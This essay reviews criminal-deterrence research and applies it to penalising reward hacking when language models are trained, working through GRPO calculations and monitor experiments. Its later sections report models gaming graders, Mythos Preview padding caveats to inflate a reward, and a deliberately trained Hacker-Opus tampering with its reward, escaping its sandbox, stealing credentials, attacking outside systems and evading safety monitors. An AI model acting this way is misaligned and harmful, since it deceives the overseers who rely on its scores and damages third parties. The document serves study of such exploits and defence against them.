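The idea goes back to the philosopher Cesare Beccaria, who wrote in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that "the certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression" than a harsher punishment that people might escape. Theories of deterrence have since distinguished between a punishment's certainty, its severity, and its celerity, which is how soon it follows the crime.

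Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned this into an economic model. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. The expected utility of the offence is:

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, including any enjoyment of it; p is the probability of conviction; f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money; and U is the value the person places on a given income.

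A small increase in p changes EU by U(Y − f) − U(Y) per unit, and a small increase in f changes it by −pU′(Y − f), where U′ is the slope of the utility curve. Both are negative, so both deter. To compare equal percentage increases, multiply the first by p and the second by f. Certainty then deters more than severity if:

p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] > pfU′(Y − f)

Dividing both sides by pf gives:

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] ÷ f > U′(Y − f)

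The left side is the average slope of the utility curve between the income after punishment and the full income. The right side is the slope at the lower end of that range. If the curve gets steeper as income rises, the left side is greater and certainty deters more. A person with such a curve prefers risk, and would choose a gamble over a sure payment equal to the gamble's average payoff. If the curve is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral and the two sides are equal. If the curve flattens as income rises, the person is risk-averse and severity deters more.

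The table shows how much expected utility falls when either the probability or the penalty rises by a tenth, for an offence that brings in 100 and carries a 20% chance of a penalty of 36. Figures are comparable only within a row.

| Offender | Utility of income x | Probability up 10% | Penalty up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Risk-neutral | x | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Risk-preferring | x² | 118 | 90 |

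Becker noted that judges and others with experience of the courts commonly believed the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity, and that no prominent theory explained why. In Becker's model, this belief can be true only if offenders prefer risk. Becker accepted this implication, citing early estimates from US state data in which crime usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment.

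Catching offenders costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. The model also implies, then, that if offenders were risk-neutral, a government could save money by cutting the probability of conviction almost to zero and raising the penalty enough to keep the expected punishment the same. It therefore matters a lot in practice whether certainty deters offenders more than severity does when the expected punishment is the same.

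The conclusion that offenders prefer risk depends on Becker's formula, which lets convicted offenders keep the income from the crime. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2014) shows that the conclusion no longer follows once offenders can lose their gains or fail in the attempt. A thief who must return the goods if caught loses them on top of the penalty, so a higher chance of arrest can deter more than a larger penalty even if the thief has no taste for risk.

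### More police on the street

The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more officers. Crime and police numbers can rise together even if the police prevent many crimes. The most convincing studies look at changes in policing that were not a response to crime.

One such change followed the bombing of the main Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994. The Argentine government posted police around the clock outside Jewish and Muslim institutions to protect them from terrorists, and the officers incidentally guarded the parked cars too. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) compared car thefts on these blocks with thefts on other blocks in the same neighbourhoods, before and after the change. Thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with no measurable effect even one or two blocks away.

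*Deterrence* (Nagin, 2017) describes several other cases. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robberies and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, was less affected. In Washington, D.C., the terrorism alert level rose from yellow to orange four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half during these alerts, and crime in the area fell. Studies in Cincinnati, New Jersey and Oregon found that offending increased after police cut back their activity.

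Police can also have more effect by concentrating on the right places. Sherman and colleagues found that 3% of addresses and intersections in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. In a later experiment, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at a random selection of these "hot spots". Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots. That is a small drop for twice the policing. It is also far smaller than the drop in Buenos Aires, probably because the guards there stayed at their posts, while the Minneapolis patrols only passed through.

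At the level of whole cities, Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, estimate that 10% more police reduces the total cost of crime by about 5%. They used data from medium and large US cities from 1960 to 2010, gave more weight to more harmful crimes, and corrected for errors in the recorded number of officers. Some of this effect may come from incapacitation, meaning that offenders can't commit crimes outside prison while they are locked up. Incapacitation is a weaker explanation for the Buenos Aires result, since locking up car thieves would have reduced thefts on the unguarded blocks too.

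### Longer sentences

In the records of young offenders in Florida, Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at 18, when the adult courts take over and penalties become much harsher. People a few weeks either side of their 18th birthday are otherwise very similar, so if severity deterred as well as certainty does, offending should drop abruptly at that age. In a 2009 version of the study, they estimated the drop at about 2% of the odds of offending and ruled out a drop of 11% or more.

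Hjalmarsson used a national survey to check whether young men noticed the change in punishment at the age of majority. When they reached that age, they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The survey showed no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

These studies usually count as evidence against severity, but the birthday also raises the chance that a conviction leads to prison. They therefore count equally against one kind of certainty. The chance of arrest presumably changes little on a person's birthday, and arrest is the stage where the police studies found their effects. Nagin draws the same distinction more generally. The probability of punishment is a product:

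P(punished) = P(caught) × P(prosecuted once caught) × P(convicted once prosecuted) × P(sentenced once convicted)

A 10% increase in any of these factors has the same effect on the total, but the effect on behaviour can differ because each stage has its own unwelcome consequences. Nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns the first factor, the probability of apprehension. Nagin therefore revises Beccaria's principle to refer to the certainty of apprehension, and warns that it does not support laws that make prison mandatory after conviction.

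Other studies do find that severity deters. California's "three strikes" law imposed at least 25 years in prison for a third offence after two convictions for certain serious or violent felonies. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. The two groups were similar in age, race and time served, but the people with two strikes had an arrest rate about 20% lower. However, the researchers concluded that the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit of the crimes avoided.

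The clearest evidence that harsher penalties deter crime comes from Italy. In July 2006, the Italian parliament released most prisoners who had three years or less left to serve. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two people convicted of the same crime could therefore face different penalties for reoffending, depending only on when their first sentence began. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) found that each additional month of suspended time lowered the probability of reoffending over the next seven months by 0.16 percentage points. They calculated that a 10% longer expected sentence reduced reoffending by about 7.4%. Lee and McCrary, who studied young people in Florida, estimated a reduction of no more than 1.3% for the same increase.

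The released Italians may have responded more because each knew exactly how many months they faced and had just experienced prison. The sentences were also fairly short, so an extra month was a noticeable increase. Both this study and the three-strikes study concern people with criminal records, who make up a large share of defendants. Doleac (2020) reports that 74% of people charged with felonies in US cities in 2009 had an earlier arrest, and 58% had a conviction.

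In another study of people with criminal records, Raphael and Ludwig found that longer sentences had no apparent deterrent effect. Under Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony convictions, who then faced much longer sentences than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond's trend in gun killings with that of other cities that had followed a similar path, and adult homicide arrests with juvenile ones.

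Nagin reconciles most of these results by suggesting that severity has diminishing returns. The first weeks or months of imprisonment deter people, but another year on a long sentence adds little. This is consistent with a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, who tried several ways of getting people to pay overdue court fines and found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail worked well. They called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin observes that they didn't call it the miracle of certainty, because even a certain consequence has to be unpleasant to deter anyone.

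Reviewers generally agree that certainty deters more than severity, but not on how firmly to say so. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary call the evidence for deterrence "mixed". They find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, and far less that it responds to harsher sentences. Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises Nagin's 2013 review, goes further and calls the certainty of getting caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Durlauf and Nagin describe their own case for moving money from prisons to police as tentative. Their caution seems better founded, because police studies and sentencing studies look at different places, people and crimes, and a 10% increase in police need not raise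 the chance of arrest by 10%. None of these studies compares equal percentage changes in certainty and severity for the same people, as Becker's derivation does.

### Laboratory experiments

In *Experimental Investigation of Deterrence*, Nagin and Pogarsky (2003) recruited 256 people to complete a survey and gave them the chance to earn a cash bonus by cheating on a quiz. They randomly varied the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Fewer people cheated when detection was more certain, but a more severe penalty did not significantly change how many cheated.

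This experiment assigned participants at random, which avoids the problem of separating cause from effect in studies of police, and it measured actual cheating instead of asking people what they would do. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that the size of the penalty had no effect. Suppose that half the participants faced each level of penalty and about a fifth of all participants cheated. The standard error of the difference would then be about 5 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Laboratory penalties are also small, and a wider range might have had more effect.

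In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, however, Friesen (2012) reports laboratory experiments on compliance with regulations in which increasing the penalty deterred violations more than an equivalent increase in the probability of punishment. Becker's model predicts this result for people who dislike risk.

The two experiments used different settings, which may explain the disagreement. Someone caught cheating on a quiz faces embarrassment as well as the penalty, however small the fine. Someone who breaks an invented regulation in an economics experiment has less reason to feel ashamed and can treat the penalty as a price. If so, certainty should have a larger advantage over severity where getting caught is itself a punishment.

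Engel and Nagin (2015), in *Who is Afraid of the Stick?*, tested Becker's explanation with an experiment that ruled out shame and impatience, so that only participants' attitudes to risk could produce a difference. Risk-averse participants responded more to severity, as Becker's model predicts. The model also predicts that risk-seeking participants will respond more to certainty, but they did so only when the sanction was so frequent and severe that the offence lost money on average.

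Offenders may not prefer risk in general. *Deterrence Works for Criminals* describes an experiment in a German prison, in which prisoners and students could steal with or without the possibility of punishment. The possibility of punishment reduced theft in both groups. Prisoners were more likely than students to be risk-seeking, but about four in five prisoners were not. If these prisoners are typical, Becker's explanation can apply to only a minority of offenders.

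### Why certainty might matter more

Impatience explains some of the advantage of certainty. The last years of a long sentence are far in the future, and people who give little weight to the future will barely consider them. Suppose a person gives each year of prison a fixed fraction d of the weight of the year before. A sentence of T years then has a total weight of:

1 + d + d² + … + d^(T−1) = (1 − d^T) ÷ (1 − d)

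Doubling the sentence multiplies this weight by 1 + d^T, which is close to 1 when T is large or d is small. The table shows how much doubling adds to the deterrent weight of different sentences.

| Sentence | Patient person (d = 0.9) | Impatient person (d = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year doubled to 2 | +90% | +70% |
| 5 years doubled to 10 | +59% | +17% |
| 10 years doubled to 20 | +35% | +3% |

Doubling the probability of any of these sentences would add 100% for both people. The calculation therefore predicts the pattern in the sentencing studies, where adding months to short sentences had a real effect and adding years to long ones had little. It gives no reason to expect certainty to matter more than severity when the penalty is an immediate fine. In the quiz experiment, the more present-oriented participants were more likely to cheat, but a laboratory penalty comes too soon for discounting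 to explain why its size made no difference.

The social penalties of arrest offer a second explanation. An arrest can lose a person their job or their family's respect, whatever sentence follows. Nagin points out that these informal penalties may be much larger than the official one, and that they depend mainly on getting caught. In Becker's terms, if the social penalty is S and the official penalty is f, the full punishment is S + f. Raising the probability of arrest by 10% raises the expected punishment by 10%, but raising f by 10% raises it by only 10% × f ÷ (S + f). If S is four times f, raising the probability of arrest has five times the effect of raising the official penalty by the same percentage. A convicted person has already suffered much of the social penalty, which would help to explain why a higher chance of prison after conviction deters less than a higher chance of arrest.

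People also have to know about a change in risk before they can respond to it. In surveys, people who think punishment is more certain report committing fewer crimes, or intending to commit fewer. Some of this association may arise because people who offend and escape punishment learn that the risk is low. A more serious problem, which Pickett and Roche (2016) raise in *Arrested Development*, is that research has not shown that people's estimates of the risk rise and fall with the actual risk. If they don't, a government could double the probability of arrest for a crime without deterring anybody.

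Visible police avoid much of this difficulty, because a thief can see an officer without knowing any statistics, but can't see a new sentencing law. Certainty may therefore appear to deter better than severity partly because it is more visible. A penalty that offenders knew precisely, as in Italy, might deter as well as a visible risk.

People tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, and this mistake can sometimes strengthen deterrence. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), it could explain why advertising a crackdown or sending a few more patrols can have a large effect when people had thought detection very unlikely.

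The effects of certainty and severity may also depend on each other. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss the hypothesis that a severe penalty deters only when the risk of receiving it is high enough to make the threat credible. Becker's formula implies a milder version, since the effect of each additional unit of penalty is proportional to p, the probability of punishment. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, an additional $1,000 fine costs a risk-neutral offender an average of $1. Studies of increased penalties where detection is rare should then find little effect, and their results would be weak evidence about severity where detection is common.

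Some police strategies raise both the certainty and the severity of punishment. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, officials met members of violent gangs and warned them that any serious violence would bring prosecution for every offence the gang had committed, including drug dealing. The threat was severe, and it applied only to serious violence, which the gangs could choose to stop. Many cities copied the approach. Nagin reports that the results of evaluations have varied, and that later assessments of the well-known programme in High Point, North Carolina, found much smaller effects than the early ones. These programmes change so many things at once that even a clear success would not show which change worked.

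### Swift and certain probation

A programme in Hawaii seemed to show that small penalties work well if they are certain and immediate. Judges there had often overlooked many breaches of probation and then sent the offender to prison for years. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which used frequent random drug tests and a few days in jail for every breach. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) evaluated it in a randomized trial of 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. Positive drug tests were also much rarer in the HOPE group.

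The US government then paid for a larger trial in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers to a copy of the programme or to ordinary probation. They found no significant overall difference in new arrests. The sites had followed the Hawaiian model closely, so poor implementation isn't a convincing explanation. A trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found no benefit.

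These failures are a serious problem for the claim that swift and certain penalties generally reduce crime, though such penalties may still reduce the specific violations they punish. HOPE made punishment more certain for a missed appointment or a failed drug test. It did not make arrest for burglary more likely, except perhaps by keeping offenders under closer watch. New crimes would fall only if complying with probation also kept people out of trouble. Addiction may also help explain the failures, because someone can decide once to pay a fine but has to decide every day to stay off drugs.

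The failures also weaken the case for swift punishment. Deterrence theorists have given less attention to swiftness, or celerity, than to certainty and severity, partly because its effect is ambiguous even in theory. A person who must pay a fine would rather pay it later, so a prompt fine is harsher, but a person facing jail might reasonably prefer to get it over with.

### Preventing the crime and catching the offender

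Police can make punishment more certain in two ways. An officer outside a bank prevents a robbery by being there, and a detective catches the robber afterwards. Nagin calls the officer's role "sentinel" and the detective's "apprehension agent", and argues that most of the deterrence from policing comes from sentinels.

The evidence that police deter crime as apprehension agents is weaker. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not increase arrests, perhaps because most people call long after the offender has left. Better investigations probably do little to raise the risk of arrest either. Hot-spots policing works mainly through the sentinel role, as did the guards in Buenos Aires.

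A sentinel's success is hard to see in police statistics, because a crime that never happens produces no arrest. In an invented example, a thief considers 100 parked cars. A guard is watching 60 of them, and the thief would have a 90% chance of arrest if he tried to steal one. For the other 40, the chance is 10%. The thief takes only the unwatched cars, so the police record 40 thefts and solve 4 of them. The recorded arrest rate is 10%, but the average risk across all 100 cars is 58%:

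(60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 0.58

Nagin rejects arrests per reported crime as a measure of the risk that deters people from offending. If the guards went home, thefts could rise to 100 while the arrest rate stayed at 10%. An official who looked only at solved crimes would miss this effect and conclude that the police were nearly useless.

Detection after a crime can still deter offenders who know that it is likely. Denmark greatly expanded its police DNA database in 2005, which made it easier to identify people on file if they offended again. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) found that adding an offender to the database reduced reoffending over the next year by up to 42%. They estimated that a 1% increase in the probability of detection reduced crime by more than 2%. The database did not make crimes harder to commit, but these offenders knew that the police had their DNA. This is the best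 evidence that police can deter crime without acting as sentinels, and it suggests that the results for detectives are weak because a typical investigation does little to change the risk of being caught.

Situational crime prevention, which the criminologist Ronald Clarke helped to develop at the British Home Office, does not rely on the police. It changes places and objects to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, with measures such as locks, better lighting and goods that are useless to a thief. A strong lock can stop even people who are indifferent to punishment, impatient or badly informed about their chances of being caught.

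In New York, Chalfin and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned bright temporary lighting to some public housing developments. Serious outdoor crimes at night fell by about 36%, after allowing for any effect on nearby areas. Lighting does not physically prevent crime, so it probably worked by making offenders more visible or by bringing more people outside. It is often hard to separate removing an opportunity from increasing the risk of detection, because some measures, such as posting a guard, do both.

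### Displacement

An offender who finds one target protected may choose another. Criminologists call this displacement. The offender can move to a different place or time, or change the method or type of crime. If every blocked crime moved to another target, protecting a target would help only its owner.

Steering-column locks reduced car theft much more when all cars had to have them. West Germany made them compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell by about 60%. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971. Mayhew and colleagues (1976) found that new cars' share of thefts fell from about 21% to 5% within a few years, but the total hardly changed because thieves took older cars instead.

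Displacement also depends on how easily offenders can substitute one crime for another. From 1980, West German police could fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. The law was meant to improve safety, but it also made stealing motorcycles riskier, because a thief who came across an unlocked one rarely had a helmet and the police could now stop him for riding without one. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts fell. Even if all the additional car thefts were displaced motorcycle thefts, they would account for only about 6% of the drop. Most of the motorcycle thefts were evidently opportunistic, and the people who would have committed them did not look for something else to steal.

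Evaluations of police and situational measures usually find limited displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational projects and found some displacement in about a quarter of their observations. In about as many, crime also fell in unprotected places nearby. Braga reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spots policing, of which seven found significant reductions in crime and none found much displacement to the immediate surroundings.

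But displacement is harder to detect than the original reduction. If guards prevent 20 thefts on one block and the thieves commit them across 200 other blocks instead, each of those blocks has only 0.1 more thefts on average, which is well within normal variation. A study that checks only the neighbouring blocks could miss all of them. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) reanalysed the Buenos Aires data and argued that some of the car thefts may have moved elsewhere, contrary to the original conclusion.

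Blattman and colleagues (2021) designed a much larger experiment in Bogotá with this problem in mind. They worked with the city to assign 1,919 high-crime streets at random to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. The direct reductions in crime were modest, and property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, though violent crime may have fallen overall. The researchers suggest that crimes with a lasting motive, such as making money, move more easily than crimes that arise from the circumstances of a particular place and moment.

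## Which deterrence findings carry over to trained agents

A higher chance of detection often discourages exploits more than a larger penalty does, both among people and in training. In training, this can happen whatever the agent's attitude to risk or punishment, because a common algorithm limits the effect of any single penalty, however large, while exploits that escape detection can still earn a reward. Threats that an agent reads in its instructions are closer to human deterrence, because their effect depends on what the agent believes and is trying to achieve.

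### Threats and training penalties

A developer can tell an agent that an audit will look for exploits and deduct points for them. This threat can work before the developer has punished anything, but only if the agent believes it and cares about the points. A developer can also deduct the points during training without mentioning them. Training then makes the penalised behaviour less likely, whether or not the model could have foreseen the penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to natural selection, in which behaviour that scores above average becomes more common.

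*Steering RL training* shows that a penalty can work without a threat. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had to solve programming problems and could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. It cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers before training, and it cheated in about 79% after training without a monitor. When a perfect monitor was used in training and each flag subtracted as many points as a correct solution earned, the rate stayed close to zero. The prompt didn't mention the monitor, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning, so it probably wasn't weighing a threat.

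Training can also make a model more responsive to threats. For example, the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. A penalty in training may therefore both discourage an exploit directly and teach the model to pay attention to what graders penalise.

### Whether models share the human mechanisms

Adding years to a long prison sentence deters people very little, partly because they are impatient and discount distant punishment. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind many reasoning models, does not discount delayed penalties within a run. It gives the whole run one score, so a penalty for an exploit in the first step counts as much as a penalty for one in the last.

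Delay matters more if the developer discovers the exploit after training has reinforced it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this happened in February 2026 during the training of Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to raise a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version that predated this behaviour, which undid three days of training. Late detection can therefore still be useful in training if the developer has kept earlier versions.

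A model that reads about a delayed penalty might discount it because the model learned from text written by impatient people. An evaluator could test this by changing only the stated delay.

In Becker's model, the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity only if offenders prefer risk. A trained agent may show this preference when it chooses between an exploit and honest work at stated odds, but training doesn't require it. An algorithm that raises the expected score is risk-neutral. Standard GRPO can be risk-seeking in effect, because it gives little extra weight to very large losses.

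A threat deters an agent, as it does a person, only if the agent knows about it, and an agent may not believe what it reads. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly because they expected the models to reject implausible claims in a prompt. A penalty in training avoids this problem because the actual rate of detection changes the model.

### Fear of later punishment

Much of criminal law relies on people's concern for their own future. A developer might hope an agent would avoid exploits for a similar reason, such as not wanting to be retrained or shut down. The best evidence on this comes from a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat.

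In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models further reinforcement learning in 80 of the company's own training environments, all known to contain exploits. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and was also willing to tamper with its own reward. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

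Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or gave it no way to score well through misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. If it has neither motive, threatening to retrain it later would have little effect, though threatening to lower its current score might deter it. However, they may have missed such motives, and a model that doesn't pursue later rewards could still avoid later punishments.

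A thief has a reason to steal even when no police officer is present, and an officer only adds a risk. For Hacker-Opus, however, the grader seems to have been the reason to cheat, so making a grader more visible could increase misconduct unless the grader also penalizes it. Monitoring alone didn't deter the model, which repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat.

These results come from one model, trained entirely in environments chosen for their flaws. In the cybersecurity tests, another language model simulated the outcomes of that model's actions. The comparison with the earlier version also can't separate the effect of flawed environments from that of more reinforcement learning in general. But Anthropic's released models, which also had extensive reinforcement learning, behaved less badly in the same simulations, so the flaws are the more likely cause.

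### Why certainty can matter more in training

In GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The algorithm then compares each score with the others in the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

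The examples below are original calculations, not experimental results. Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Seven score 1, and the eighth is an exploit that the monitor detects, so it scores −P. The group average is (7 − P) ÷ 8. The exploit is 7(1 + P) ÷ 8 below this average, and each of the other attempts is (1 + P) ÷ 8 above it. The standard deviation is (1 + P)√7 ÷ 8.

The factor (1 + P) cancels when we divide by the standard deviation. The exploit's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of 1/√7, or about +0.38. A penalty of 1 point therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1,000. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives −2.47 and +0.35.)

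*ViRA* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) proves the same result for groups of any size. In its example, an agent receives a small penalty for using a zoom tool one more time than necessary. If 12 attempts all give the correct answer and only one is penalized, that attempt's advantage is −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct has an advantage of only −1.

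Now suppose the task is so hard that the seven honest attempts fail and score 0. An exploit that escapes detection scores 1 and has an advantage of +2.65, while a detected one has an advantage of −2.65 for any penalty above zero. These figures follow from a formula in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) for groups with only two different scores. On average, training reinforces the exploit unless the monitor catches more than half of these exploits, and a larger penalty makes no difference.

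If four of the eight attempts in a group are exploits and the monitor has a 20% chance of catching each one, it misses all four in 41% of such groups (0.8⁴), and each exploit scores 1. If the honest attempts succeed too, every score is the same and the group has no effect on the model. If the honest attempts fail, each exploit has an advantage of +1 and training reinforces it.

The table shows an exploit's average advantage across all groups of this kind, including those where the monitor catches some or all of the exploits. It assumes the four honest attempts fail.

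| Penalty | 20% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +0.55 | +0.18 |
| 10 points | +0.21 | −0.27 |
| Unlimited | +0.14 | −0.35 |

Doubling the chance of detection lowers the exploit's advantage slightly more than increasing the penalty tenfold does. With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of 10 points, the exploit's expected score is −1.2, compared with 0 for an honest failure. An agent that compared expected scores would stop using the exploit, but training still reinforces it. In this example, no penalty is large enough to prevent that until the chance of detection reaches about 25%.

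Each extra point of penalty has less effect than the one before, as it does for Becker's risk-preferring offenders. Here, though, the pattern comes from the training algorithm, and the model itself may have no preference for risk.

The table assumes that the monitor catches or misses each exploit independently. If all four attempts use the same trick, the monitor may catch either all of them or none. With a 20% chance of detection, it would miss all four in 80% of groups, and the average advantage would be +0.6 regardless of the penalty.

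#### Where the calculation doesn't apply

The penalty's size matters more if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out this step. Without it, a penalty of 1 point in the first example would give the detected exploit an advantage of −1.75, and a penalty of 10 would give it −9.6. In the example with four exploits, any penalty above 4 points would discourage them, even with a 20% chance of detection. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved the quality of open-ended writing, so developers might have other reasons to leave it out.

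Many tasks also combine several rewards, such as those for correctness and brevity. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) shows that normalising the combined score changes a penalty's weight from task to task and weakens it most on tasks of medium difficulty. Normalising the penalty separately avoids this distortion.

The largest uncertainty is how often honest attempts succeed. If all seven honest attempts in a group succeed, an undetected exploit has an advantage of zero and a detected one has an advantage of −2.65, so any chance of detection discourages exploits. Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for graders that make random errors. In their analysis, correct solutions eventually prevail if the grader accepts them more often than wrong ones, and errors mainly slow this down. A monitor that catches only 20% of exploits could be enough to discourage them if the model sometimes solves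 the task honestly, which gives training honest solutions to reinforce.

Undetected errors don't always spread, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with test suites whose ordinary gaps let some faulty programs pass. The model kept producing such programs, but they didn't become a larger share of its output.

### What happens when developers vary the penalty

Experiments show that the size of a penalty can matter. In one run in *Steering RL training*, a correct program earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for using the right format. The monitor caught about 90% of exploits, and each detected exploit lost 3 points. That left it with 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, while an undetected exploit earned 3.5. Exploits averaged 0.8 points, more than honest failures, and they became more common.

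The experimenters suggest that a penalty of 4 points would probably have prevented this, because the average exploit would then have scored −0.1. The calculations above imply that a penalty must first make a detected exploit score lower than an honest failure. Once it does, further increases may have much less effect.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested the same model and exploit more widely, with ten training runs for each design. They set the penalty at half, once or twice the reward for a correct solution, and separately varied how readily the monitor flagged answers. The model still learned to cheat when the penalty was small or the monitor flagged few exploits. Raising the penalty or flagging more exploits reduced the share of runs in which exploits took over.

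This is the closest test in training of the certainty of punishment against its severity, but it doesn't show which matters more, because penalty and detection didn't change by the same percentage and the monitors that caught more exploits also raised more false alarms. Also, when the penalty was at its largest and rose with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with a model that had largely stopped giving correct answers.

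*hacktrace* (2026) likewise found that only strong penalties suppressed cheating in an 8-billion-parameter model. With longer training, its monitor reduced cheating to zero, while another monitor with the same penalty weight left it at 50.9%. At half that weight, however, its monitor did worse than the other one, so a better monitor may still need a large enough penalty.

The average chance of detection can also mislead. Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones that made mistakes at random. A simulated monitor that was right 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors tend to miss particular kinds of exploit, and training can reinforce those kinds, whereas random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn.

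In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that reliably accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", one model learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. Gupta and Joshi report that the model didn't learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

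Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals, which is a kind of audit. When the exploit didn't interfere with correct work, using the perfect grader on one training step in ten was usually enough to prevent accuracy from collapsing, but the "python" exploit required it on every second step. In most cases the model still used the chosen word and learned to combine it with correct answers.

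### Which findings transfer

The table compares what we know about people with the two ways of discouraging an agent.

| Finding about people | When an agent reads a threat | When training applies a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty often matters more than severity | Unclear; depends on how the model weighs the stated risk and penalty | Often true, because normalisation limits the effect of severity |
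| Extra severity has diminishing returns | Unclear | True with normalised scores, for reasons unrelated to impatience |
| People respond to the risk they perceive | True | Not necessary; actual detection changes the model |
| Delay can weaken punishment | Unclear | Delay within a run makes no difference, but late detection lets training reinforce the exploit first |
| Better lawful options reduce offending | Plausible | True in one experiment with easier problems |
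| Offenders may switch to unguarded targets | Plausible | True when the monitor consistently misses one kind of exploit |

Wong and colleagues provide the evidence on lawful options. Without any monitor, exploits took over in every training run on their hard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, they took over in 60% of runs, and on average 70 steps later. Honest solutions can win in training simply because the model produces enough of them for the algorithm to reinforce, whereas a person might choose honest work because it pays better than crime.

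Training can shift a model from one kind of exploit to another without the model planning it. A thief who sees a guard decides to go elsewhere, but a model only has to produce several kinds of exploit by chance. If a monitor catches 95% of one kind and none of another, training can make the second kind more common. The monitor's average detection rate then falls, even though its rate for each kind hasn't changed.

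Højmark and colleagues warn that a penalty might teach a reward-seeking model only where a behaviour is penalised, so that the model continues it elsewhere. A low exploit rate in the environments where training applied the penalty can't rule this out. After training, detecting an exploit doesn't change the model unless the developer retrains it. Without retraining, monitoring has to prevent the harm directly or rely on the model's belief that it will be caught.

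## Designing a grader that leaves few exploits and makes them unprofitable

The surest way to lower an exploit rate is to remove the exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, fairly simple hardening cut the rate by almost 90%, and agents still solved about as many tasks. Developers rarely find every exploit, so the next step is to make honest work more likely to earn credit. Agents then have less to gain from the remaining exploits, so less detection and smaller penalties are enough to make those exploits unprofitable. After each change, developers also have to check whether agents have switched to another exploit.

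### Removing exploits

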